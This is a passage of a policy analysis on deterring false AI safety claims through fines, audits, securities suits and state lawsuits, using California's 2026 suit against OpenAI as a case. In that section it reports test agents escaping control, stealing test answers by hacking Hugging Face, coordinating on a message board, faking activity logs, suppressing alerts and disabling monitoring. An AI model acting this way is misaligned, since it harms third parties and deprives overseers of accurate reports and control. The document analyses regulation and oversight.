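EU competition cases may be a better guide to AI fines, because the Commission itself decides both and the EU's courts review its decisions. In 2009 it fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion. A court annulled the fine in 2022, and the EU's highest court upheld the annulment in 2024, fifteen years after the Commission's decision. Also in 2024, Google got a €1.49 billion fine over its advertising contracts annulled. Under the AI Act, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so a developer that appeals risks a larger one.

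Suppose a developer expects the courts to annul a third of such fines and halve the rest. A $400 million fine then costs it about $133 million on average, and the probability of the Commission imposing one has to exceed 15% to deter the lie. This is more than ten times the probability needed if the developer expected to pay the 3% maximum. The audits in the running example could still achieve it, whereas a single $1 million fine would not deter the lie even if it were certain.

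### The case for low maximums

Legislators have several reasons to keep fines small. One is that courts make mistakes, and they will make more while terms such as "materially misleading" are new to AI and frameworks are as ambiguous as OpenAI's was in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A truthful developer with $50 billion in revenue would lose an average of $7.5 million per claim if each claim carried a 0.5% chance of a wrongful fine at the full 3% of revenue.

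A low maximum is a crude protection against such mistakes because it also protects developers who lie. The states already tie the fine to the severity of the violation, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement. A court can use that discretion to impose a small fine in a doubtful case, but a $1 million maximum prevents it from imposing a large one for a deliberate lie.

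Smaller companies have a stronger case against large fixed fines. A $200 million fine, which would deter the lie if the chance of being caught were 10%, is 40% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but only about a day and a half of revenue for OpenAI. This difference is a reason to link the maximum fine to revenue. With a maximum of 3% of yearly revenue, the smaller company would risk about $15 million, and it would usually have less to gain from an early release.

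The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines. In 1994 Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, though the law required him to report sums above $10,000. The government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that this would be grossly disproportional to his offense, partly because he lawfully owned the money and his failure to report it had deprived the government only of information. A developer could make a similar argument against a large fine for a false safety claim that led to no accident.

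That defence is weaker for a company that lied for profit. In a 2005 case about a tobacco company that illegally gave away cigarettes, California's Supreme Court held that courts should consider the offender's culpability and ability to pay, as well as the harm and the penalties under similar laws. A fine several times larger than a $20 million gain could probably survive that test, but the $2 billion fine needed if the chance of being fined were 1% might not. The constitutional limit leaves room for fines far above $1 million, but it may stop a state from making up for very rare audits with enormous fines.

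Defenders of low maximums can also argue that the fine is the smallest part of the punishment, since customers will leave a developer that a court finds has lied. If the chance of being caught is 10%, lost business would have to cost the developer another $199 million to deter the false claim. That is only 0.4% of OpenAI's yearly revenue, although the company would have to lose more revenue than that to lose $199 million in profit.

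Evidence from other industries suggests that some kinds of misconduct damage a company's reputation much more than others. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated in 2008 that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. But Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that companies that broke environmental laws lost almost nothing this way. Investors and customers punish a company that cheats them, but people who live near a polluting factory seldom do business with the company that owns it.

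False safety claims can harm both a developer's customers and people who aren't its customers. A bank that chose a model because of its developer's security claims may cancel its contract if it learns they were false. Most people at risk from a biological weapon buy nothing from the developer, or cannot tell whether its competitors are more honest. Reputation is therefore likely to deter lies about risks to customers better than lies about catastrophic risks, which are the ones these laws cover.

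### The law runs out before the money does

A company's wealth also limits how much it can pay in fines. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls a lack of assets to cover potential liabilities *judgment-proofness*.

The statutory cap limits fines on the largest AI developers far more than their wealth does. OpenAI takes in $200 million in a day and a half and $1.5 billion in eleven days, but California can fine it at most $1 million for a violation. Wealth would become the tighter limit only if a court held a developer liable for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything it owns.

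A company with large revenues may still have little cash to spare. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and The Register, which Tsai also quotes, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at nearly $1 trillion. If investors stopped funding a developer in that position, a large fine might bankrupt it. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, a fine of a few hundred million dollars could be enough.

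## What can a false claim cost beyond the capped fine?

The $1 million cap applies only to fines under SB 53. A developer that makes a false safety claim may also face suits under consumer-protection and securities law, and may lose customers. No statute caps the total. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law on 16 November 2026, in one of the first cases over what a leading developer said about its internal safety procedures.

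### California's suit against OpenAI

The suit followed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well some experimental models could hack. According to Mission Local, AI agents running on those models broke in to steal the test answers. About 1,200 of them found a message board where agents left notes for one another, and 700 joined the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

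California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from doing damage outside. He alleges that for weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also alleges that it deliberately tested models without the safeguards it builds into its public ones, and that it broke its internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), one of these policies was the continuous monitoring called for in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

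An auditor could have checked the statement about monitoring by staging an escape and timing the response. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only days later, when Hugging Face, the victim, told it about the attack. If so, OpenAI did not know how badly its monitoring had failed, and its statements may have been careless rather than deliberately false. The statements might have gone unchallenged for much longer if the agents had attacked a company that didn't notice.

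METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an outside review in late August. OpenAI limited the review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the reviewers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They could therefore describe what the agents did, but could not say whether OpenAI had told the truth about its monitoring.

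Bonta alleges that the attack was one of many. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The disclosure would be misleading if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list, but disclosing fewer incidents than occurred is not in itself a false claim. In October, OpenAI itself reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

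The two sides also disagree about how far OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that it had received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. But those steps do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading.

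Withholding records can save a company money, just as forging them can. Suppose the state would have a 60% chance of proving a deception that carries $100 million in penalties if it had complete records, but only a 30% chance with incomplete ones. Withholding the records then saves the company $30 million on average, unless a court forces it to produce them or penalises the refusal.

### Why SB 53's incident rules did not apply

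SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". A California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists four kinds of incident:

| Critical safety incident | Why the attack fell outside it |
|---|---|
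| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this causes death or injury | Nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | The damage was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | The agents were in a test, though it was a test of hacking |

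The last row is the most debatable. The agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to the METR and Redwood report. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for tests did not apply. But the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk, and the state evidently did not think it had.

As a result, SB 53 may not require a report of the incidents that would expose a false claim about testing. California learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company, which had originally opposed the law, later asked the state to toughen it. Singer and colleagues also want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

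The gap affects only incident reporting. SB 53's ban on false statements applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. The caption of Bonta's complaint nevertheless cites only California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and its public-nuisance law, and press accounts describe no claim under SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly. The UCL forbids "unlawful" business practices, so a prosecutor can treat a breach of another statute as a UCL violation.

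The UCL also forbids "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices. To show that a statement was fraudulent under the UCL, a prosecutor has to prove only that it was likely to deceive the public, not that the company meant to deceive or that the statement concerned catastrophic risk. The UCL has no good-faith exception like SB 53's, so it offers honest developers less protection.

### How the count decides the penalty

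The maximum UCL penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Bonta named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so each violation could cost them $5,000 in total. The law does not cap the number of violations, and a court could count them in very different ways. The table applies some possible counting methods to OpenAI, using invented figures for documents, days and customers.

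| One violation for each … | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Document containing a misleading claim | 10 | $50,000 |
| Loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Day that a misleading claim stayed online | 365 | $1.8 million |
| Agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Hostile action during the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Californian customer who received a misleading claim | 1 million | $5 billion |

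Californian courts have accepted both small and very large counts of violations. The online retailer Overstock exaggerated its discounts, and a court penalised it for each day it did so, totalling $6.8 million. A court of appeal upheld the penalty in 2017. In a case against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, the trial judge counted about 275,000 violations, based mainly on the number of deceptive documents and messages the company had circulated. The judge imposed $1,250 for each, a total of about $344 million. In 2022, a court of appeal cut this to $302 million because nobody had shown what the company's sales staff said in some conversations.

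A false safety claim is more likely to count as only a few violations. Johnson & Johnson sent brochures to doctors and patients, whereas a developer usually reports its tests in technical documents that few customers read. If the chance of a penalty is 10%, deterring the $20 million lie would take more than 40,000 violations, each fined the full $5,000. A court could easily count that many if the developer had emailed the claim to all its customers, but probably not if the claim appeared only in a safety report.

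Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Unlike a fixed fine, this remedy grows with the gain, but Cooter pointed out that it removes the reason to lie only if courts impose it every time.

OpenAI could lose more money from court orders to change its practices than from the penalties. If releasing a model a week early raises that week's revenue by 5%, as assumed earlier, a court-ordered four-week delay would cost OpenAI about $190 million in revenue. That is close to the $200 million fine needed to deter the lie if the chance of being caught is 10%. A judge would be more likely to order such a delay to prevent further attacks than to punish a false statement.

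The nuisance claim has no penalty per violation either. In an earlier California case, three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, mainly to remove the hazard, a sum based on the cost of cleaning up old houses. Cleanup is harder to define for AI agents, apart from making the tests safer.

### Other states and private groups

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its own law against deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm he allegedly caused Floridians. Such a claim could deter a manager who would gain from a lie that would hurt the company. Florida law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, four times the Californian figure, but the total again depends on the number of violations counted.

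By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI, according to Boone, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice. These suits mostly concern how a product behaves with its users, which outsiders can test, so they may show little about how courts would handle a false claim about an internal procedure.

Also in November, advocacy groups sued five AI developers under the UCL. Only the state and certain local prosecutors can collect the $2,500 penalties. Private plaintiffs can ask for court orders and the return of money, but only if they themselves lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023, California's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this condition by spending money to counter the practice, other than on the lawsuit itself.

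Even a suit that wins no money can raise the chance of detection. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, so the Attorney General's office is no longer the only outside body that can obtain the evidence. But a group that sues without good evidence can impose large legal costs on a truthful developer.

### When investors can sue

A false safety claim can also deceive the people who buy a developer's shares. Two parts of federal law cover most such cases. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942, covers deception connected with any purchase or sale of shares.

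| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Those in the registration statement | Any that could deceive investors, including interviews and blog posts |
| Who can sue | People who bought shares sold under that document | People who bought or sold shares because of the deception, and the SEC |
| Intent | The company is liable even for an honest error | The company must have known the statement was false or been reckless |
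| What investors recover | Their loss below the offering price, unless something else caused it | The loss that the deception caused |

Under either rule, the sum grows with the size of the company. Suppose a developer sells $20 billion of shares, and its registration statement falsely says that it ran every required test. If the price falls 5% below the offering price when the truth comes out, buyers could claim $1 billion. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost is $100 million, enough to deter a lie worth $20 million. If the developer had sold only $2 billion of shares, the expected cost would be $10 million, too little to deter the same lie.

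Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable under Section 11, unless they reasonably investigated the statements and believed them. A careful bank might therefore ask to see the test records before the sale, which would amount to a small audit.

If Anthropic goes ahead with its planned sale of shares, any false statement of fact about safety in its registration statement could cost it far more than SB 53's maximum fine. OpenAI's investors have some protection even without a public sale, because Rule 10b-5 also covers private sales of shares.

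For a publicly traded company, damages under Rule 10b-5 depend on how much the lie raised the share price and how many shares investors bought at the inflated price. If a false claim raised the value of a $500 billion company by 2%, and investors bought 30% of the shares before the truth emerged, they would have overpaid by $3 billion. With the same percentages, investors in a $5 billion company would have overpaid by $30 million.

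But companies settle most of these cases for a small part of what investors say they lost. The median securities class action settlement in 2024 was about $14 million, according to the consulting firm Cornerstone Research. If the $500 billion company settled for 5% of the $3 billion, it would pay $150 million. At a 10% chance of exposure, the expected cost would be $15 million, so the $20 million lie would still be profitable.

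Investors can recover only what they lost themselves. If a developer skips a test for biological weapons and its share price never falls, investors have no loss to claim, however much danger the public was in.

### What regulators have collected

US regulators have already punished companies for *AI washing*, which means exaggerating how much a product relies on AI or what the AI can do. The penalties have mostly been small. In March 2024, the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Delphia had falsely said that it used its clients' data to improve its investment algorithm, which is close to a process claim. In 2025, accessiBe agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people.

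Individuals can also face criminal charges and prison. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who put in more than $40 million. Prosecutors allege he told them that AI completed purchases that workers in the Philippines actually made by hand. The threat of prison could deter a manager who could not pay a $10 million fine.

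The closest precedents for safety claims come from older industries. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2022, Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive Dennis Muilenburg $1 million, to settle SEC charges that they had misled investors about the plane's safety. Muilenburg had told investors that nothing had slipped through the plane's certification process, but the SEC said he knew of facts that cast doubt on this. He and Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges.

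In the other case, a dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed in 2019, killing 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits, obtained fraudulent stability certificates for the dam, and told investors that its dams were safe. Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the case. The case is also a warning for AI auditing, because Vale had allegedly corrupted the audits meant to catch it.

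In these two cases, the SEC used securities law to punish false statements about safety, even though most of the dead were not shareholders. So securities law can reach claims whose main victims are third parties. But both penalties followed disasters. If Vale's dam had held, the SEC probably wouldn't have discovered the false certificates, and investors probably wouldn't have lost anything.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order forbidding further deception, without waiting for a disaster, and then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges of violating it. That was about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, a larger share than the 3% the EU's AI Act allows. A developer placed under a similar order for lying about safety would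 risk far more by lying again than it did the first time.

### How a developer could defend itself

Courts do not hold companies liable for *puffery*, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major hack in 2020, shows where the boundary may lie. In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed the SEC's claims about press releases and blog posts in which SolarWinds said it took security seriously. The judge allowed the SEC to pursue its claims about a statement on the company's website describing its password rules and its controls on who could use its systems. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent.

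By the same reasoning, "we are committed to rigorous testing" is probably puffery, whereas "we ran the biological-weapons test on 3 March" is a statement of fact. This gives developers a much stronger reason to be vague than SB 53's capped fine does, because more money is at stake.

A company can also argue that a statement was only its opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the US Supreme Court ruled that an honestly held opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. "We believe our model is safe" could mislead in the same way if the developer skipped the tests that investors would expect it to rely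 on.

Since 1995, federal law has shielded many *forward-looking statements* from investor suits if the company attaches meaningful warnings. A developer could use this defence for a promise to test its next model, but not for a claim that it has already tested the model. The protection also doesn't apply to a company's first public sale of shares.

A general warning does not always protect a company from lawsuits when the problem has already occurred. In 2018, Google found a software flaw that had exposed the data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, left the flaw out of its next quarterly reports to investors. In 2021, an appeals court allowed shareholders to sue, partly because Alphabet had described such problems only as possibilities. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. A developer might run the same risk if it warned that its agents could escape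 from a test when they had already done so.

The last common defence is that the statement was not material. US courts judge the materiality of an uncertain event by both its probability and its size. A skipped test that slightly raised the chance of a catastrophe could therefore be material even if the catastrophe remained very unlikely. But materiality depends on whether a reasonable investor would care, and an investor might care only about the damage the company would have to pay for.

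### Would customers and investors punish the lie?

In a 2008 study, Karpoff, Lee and Martin examined 585 American companies that the SEC had pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. They measured the fall in each company's market value when news of the misconduct came out, then subtracted the part that corrected the inflated price and the part that reflected legal penalties. They treated the rest as lost reputation, meaning that investors expected lower sales or higher costs because people would trust the company less.

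When the truth emerged, a company lost every dollar by which it had inflated its value, plus another $0.36 per dollar through legal penalties and $2.71 through lost reputation. If the same ratios applied to a false safety claim that raised a developer's value by $20 million, exposure would cost the developer about $81 million. The claim would lose money on average if the chance of exposure was above 25%.

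The method attributes to reputation any loss that the researchers failed to subtract. For example, investors may conclude from one false statement that the whole company is badly run. The sample also includes only cases the SEC chose to pursue, which were probably more serious than the average misstatement.

John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) tested whether the loss of reputation depends on who is harmed, using companies that British financial regulators had fined. The regulators did not announce a case until they had imposed the penalty, so the share price reacted to the misconduct and the fine at the same time. The loss of reputation was on average almost nine times the fine. The researchers found this kind of loss only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, and not when it had harmed third parties.

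Without the $2.71 for lost reputation, the developer would lose only about $27 million if the $20 million lie were exposed. The chance of exposure would then have to be above 74%, instead of 25%, to deter the lie.

A developer's customers might save money if it skipped a test for biological weapons and charged less, but they might still leave if they expected new regulation or did not want to be associated with the developer.

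The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The victim was another company, and OpenAI said its own customers' data and services were unaffected. But a business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its computers has reason to worry about agents that escape a test and fake their logs, and may doubt OpenAI's other claims about controlling them. Reputation may therefore deter false claims about containment and monitoring, though neither study included AI developers.

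Employees may also react to lies that customers ignore. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 people at leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, and that at least one Anthropic researcher has publicly resigned over safety concerns. Some of them presumably chose their employer partly because they believed what it said about safety. If a false claim drove away 20 researchers who each cost $5 million to replace, the developer would lose $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum fine.

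## Which mix of audits and penalties would deter false claims?

If auditors check 13% of claims and expose 80% of the false ones they check, deterring a lie worth $20 million takes a fine of at least $192 million or so. US state laws on AI allow fines of $1 million to $3 million per violation. Legislators could raise the fine, but they could also change whom auditors check, when they check, and what else a company loses if it is caught.

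| Design | What it changes |
|---|---|
| More audits for past offenders | Raises a for companies caught before, and makes being caught costlier |
| A lower fine for companies that confess | Exposes some false claims without an audit |
| A fine that is a multiple of the gain | Makes F grow with G |
| Certification by executives | Adds a personal penalty for the people who decide |
| A check before each release | Raises a to 100%, and removes most of G if the check exposes the lie |
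| Delay of a release as a punishment | Makes the penalty grow with G |

### More audits for past offenders

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why most American firms obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, the regulator rarely inspects firms with good records. A firm caught breaking the rules moves into a second group that faces more inspections and heavier fines, and it must pass an inspection to leave.

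Suppose a developer can gain $20 million a year by lying, the fine is $10 million, and an audit catches a lie 80% of the time. Even if auditors checked every developer every year, the expected penalty would be only $8 million, so all of them would lie. Now suppose auditors check 5% of developers with clean records and all those on probation, and that one clean audit ends probation. A developer that lies while on probation gains $12 million on average after fines, but has an 80% chance of staying on probation another year. That extra year would cost it about $19 million, because it would lose the chance to lie with a clean record, when audits are rare. The expected loss is about $15 million, which is more than the $12 million gain, so the developer does better by telling the truth while on probation.

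With 100 developers, about nine audits a year would keep four honest, whereas 100 audits spread evenly would keep none honest. But with the nine audits, the other 96 would still lie, and the four would be honest only so that they could go back to lying.

Probation deters more if it is itself costly to the developer. In the running example, ten audits a year and a $200 million fine did not deter the 100 developers from lying, because the expected penalty was only $16 million. If being caught also led to a probation that cost the developer $60 million in outside reviews and slower releases, the expected penalty would rise to $20.8 million. All 100 would then tell the truth, so the auditor would never have to put any of them on probation.

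Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan tested Harrington's model in a laboratory in 2006. People broke the rules more when compliance cost more, but their behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicts. With only a dozen or so AI developers to oversee, a regulator could audit all of them every year and use each developer's record to decide how deep its audit should go. A company caught lying might face several years of AAL-3 audits, while the others would have AAL-2 audits.

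### Lower fines for companies that confess

Kaplow and Shavell's 1994 argument for lower fines after self-reporting also applies to lies. Suppose a liar has a 10% chance of paying a $250 million fine, for an expected fine of $25 million. The state offers a fine of $24 million to any developer that confesses before an investigation starts. A developer that has already lied saves $1 million on average by confessing, but one that is still deciding whether to tell a lie worth $20 million would expect to lose money by lying, whether or not it later confessed.

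Auditors do not need to check claims that developers have admitted are false. If 20 of 100 developers confessed, checking 13% of the rest would take about ten audits, instead of the 13 needed if none confessed. A confession can also come early enough for the developer to run the missing test before the model does harm.

If the discount for confessing is too large, a developer can profit by lying and then confessing. With a confession fine of $5 million, it could lie, release its model early, confess, and keep $15 million of its $20 million gain. One solution is to make it give up the whole gain and pay another $1 million. Confessing would then cost $21 million, which is more than the developer gained but less than the $25 million it expects to pay if it stays silent.

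The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar policy. Since 1995 it has waived the punitive part of the fine for companies that find, report and fix their own violations, but it can still collect what they saved by breaking the rules. In a 2008 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that companies were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. In 2011 they found that companies that reported themselves went on to comply better.

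Developers will therefore confess only if they face a credible threat of punishment. With a 5% chance of a $1 million fine under SB 53, the expected fine is $50,000, so a developer would confess only if doing so cost less than that, and its legal fees alone might cost more.

### Fines based on the gain

A fine set as a multiple of the gain from a false claim rises with that gain. If the probability of a penalty is 10%, the fine has to be more than ten times the gain to deter a false claim, whether the gain is $20 million or $2 billion.

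With frequent audits, the fine can be a much smaller multiple of the gain from lying. Suppose an auditor checks every important claim once a year and exposes 80% of the false ones, and the fine is three times the gain. Lying then loses money on average if more than 42% of exposed lies lead to a fine. If forged records cut the detection rate to 40%, more than 83% of exposed lies must lead to a fine.

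The gain from a false claim is hard to measure. The EPA has used a computer model called BEN since the 1980s to estimate what a polluter saved by delaying or avoiding spending on pollution controls. A court could estimate the savings from a skipped AI test in the same way, but the value of an earlier release is much harder to estimate. If $19 million of the $20 million gain came from the earlier release and the court could prove only the $1 million cost of the test, a fine of three times the gain would be $3 million instead of $60 million. Fines linked to revenue avoid this problem, though revenue is only a rough guide to how much a developer gained from a particular lie.

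### Making executives sign

After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the offence is wilful.

Signing a claim makes it harder for executives to plead ignorance, so they have a reason to check it. Many protect themselves by asking subordinates to sign similar statements, which give auditors more records to compare.

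The evidence on whether certification improved financial reporting is mixed. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered executives of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no significant reaction in share prices, which suggests that investors learned little from the certifications. But Beverly Hirtle found that bank shares rose when executives certified, especially at banks whose finances were hard for outsiders to judge. AI developers are also hard for outsiders to judge.

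Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys reported in 2008 that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but changed real business decisions more to reach earnings targets. The Act made many other changes besides requiring executives to certify financial reports, so certification may not have caused either shift. An AI executive who had to certify that a test took place might similarly order an easier test.

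Convictions are also uncertain. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

### Checking or delaying a release

When an auditor checks a model before release, a developer profits from lying about testing only if the auditor misses the lie. If the auditor catches 80% of lies, the developer keeps its $20 million gain one time in five, or $4 million on average. A fine of just over $5 million then deters the lie, compared with just over $25 million if the auditor checks every claim after release.

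Checking claims before release would also cost honest developers money. If each check delayed a release by two weeks, and releasing a model a week earlier added 5% to that week's revenue, OpenAI would lose about $96 million in revenue per release at its current size. With six releases a year, it would lose more than $570 million, far more than even the deepest audits would cost. A state could limit this cost by requiring advance checks only for models whose dangers it could not reverse after release, and auditing other claims later.

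Delay can also be a punishment. Suppose a developer skips a test to release its model a week early, and has a 10% chance of being penalized. If a week's delay costs as much as a week's head start brings in, delaying its next release by more than ten weeks would deter it. A ten-week delay would have cost about $23 million at Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025, and about $650 million by the third quarter of 2026, so the penalty would have grown with revenue without any change in the law.

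But a delay wastes value that a fine would only transfer, because customers go without the model. Competitors with weaker safeguards may also win those customers. A court can refund a wrongful fine, but it can't undo a delay. If a truthful developer of OpenAI's size had a 0.5% chance of a wrongful ten-week delay, its expected loss would be about $2.4 million. A large fine is therefore the better penalty where the law allows one, and delay makes most sense when the model may be dangerous.

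Officials could also use the power to delay a release for political ends, for instance by holding up a model until its developer changed how it answered questions about the government. It can be hard to tell whether officials are acting for political reasons. As a candidate in 2016, Donald Trump promised to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, which owned CNN, a news channel he often attacked. His Justice Department sued to block the deal in 2017 and denied any political motive. AT&T won, but the purchase took about 20 months to complete.

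Written reasons, short time limits and quick appeals would make such abuse harder, but they would also give a developer with a dangerous model more opportunities to resist.

### The FRONTIER Act

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI in the US Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

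| Bill | Who checks | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

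The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, sets out audit powers and penalties in detail. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so some of these provisions may have changed.

The July text requires a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, in which the auditor has access to the developer's records, staff and systems. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time so that the company could not remove anything first.

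The verifier would also have seven days to tell the government if it found that part of the company's earlier response to an assessment was no longer accurate. This could catch statements that were true when the company made them but had since become false. The government could order extra assessments at any time, for example after an incident, so it could check a company with a poor record more often. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. This would give it a reason to resist pressure from companies, though each company would still choose which licensed verifier to hire.

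Developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified, so the government would have had a reason to compare it with OpenAI's public claims.

The bill's main ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only the report a developer publishes with a new model, and only statements the developer knows to be inaccurate or to give a false impression. Separate provisions penalise false information in a large developer's yearly ownership statement, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the report that the largest companies send the government after each assessment. None of these provisions would cover a careless claim in the report on a new model or a lie in a blog post. The July text would also stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting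 rules on AI companies, which could displace much of SB 53, though general consumer-protection laws such as the UCL would survive. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill does not override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act's penalty could be much larger than California's. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes it as up to $1 million "per violation per day". With yearly audits, a false claim would be about eight months old on average when the audit report came out. If the penalty applied to each of those days, the maximum would be about $243 million, and a 10% chance of paying it would deter a lie worth $20 million to the company.

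A defence lawyer could argue that a developer makes a false statement once, on the day it publishes the report, so fines should not accumulate daily. Daily fines are easier to apply to a skipped test, because the developer remains in breach until it runs the test. They also give a developer that discovers a mistake a reason to correct it quickly.

The federal attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive reports from the regulator. If three offices each had an independent 30% chance of suing over an exposed lie, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one would sue. However, a state could not start a case while a federal case over the same violation was pending, so a weak federal case could delay a stronger state one.

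The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", so suspension could not be used to punish every false claim. A first order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, though the Secretary could renew the final order with a new finding. The company could ask for a hearing, but courts could review the first order only after a final one, except on constitutional grounds. On the revenue assumption above, 45 days without a new model would cost OpenAI about $310 million before a court looked at the facts.

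Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day. That maximum is more than the roughly $7 million a day OpenAI would gain from keeping the model on sale, but it would be too low if OpenAI's revenue doubled. People who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years, a threat that does not weaken as revenue grows.

Other legislators have proposed a minimum fine. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senator Josh Hawley would impose at least $1 million a day on companies that did not comply with a federal testing programme. A minimum stops courts from imposing token fines, but it also applies when they convict a company by mistake.

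### Licences and resident evaluators

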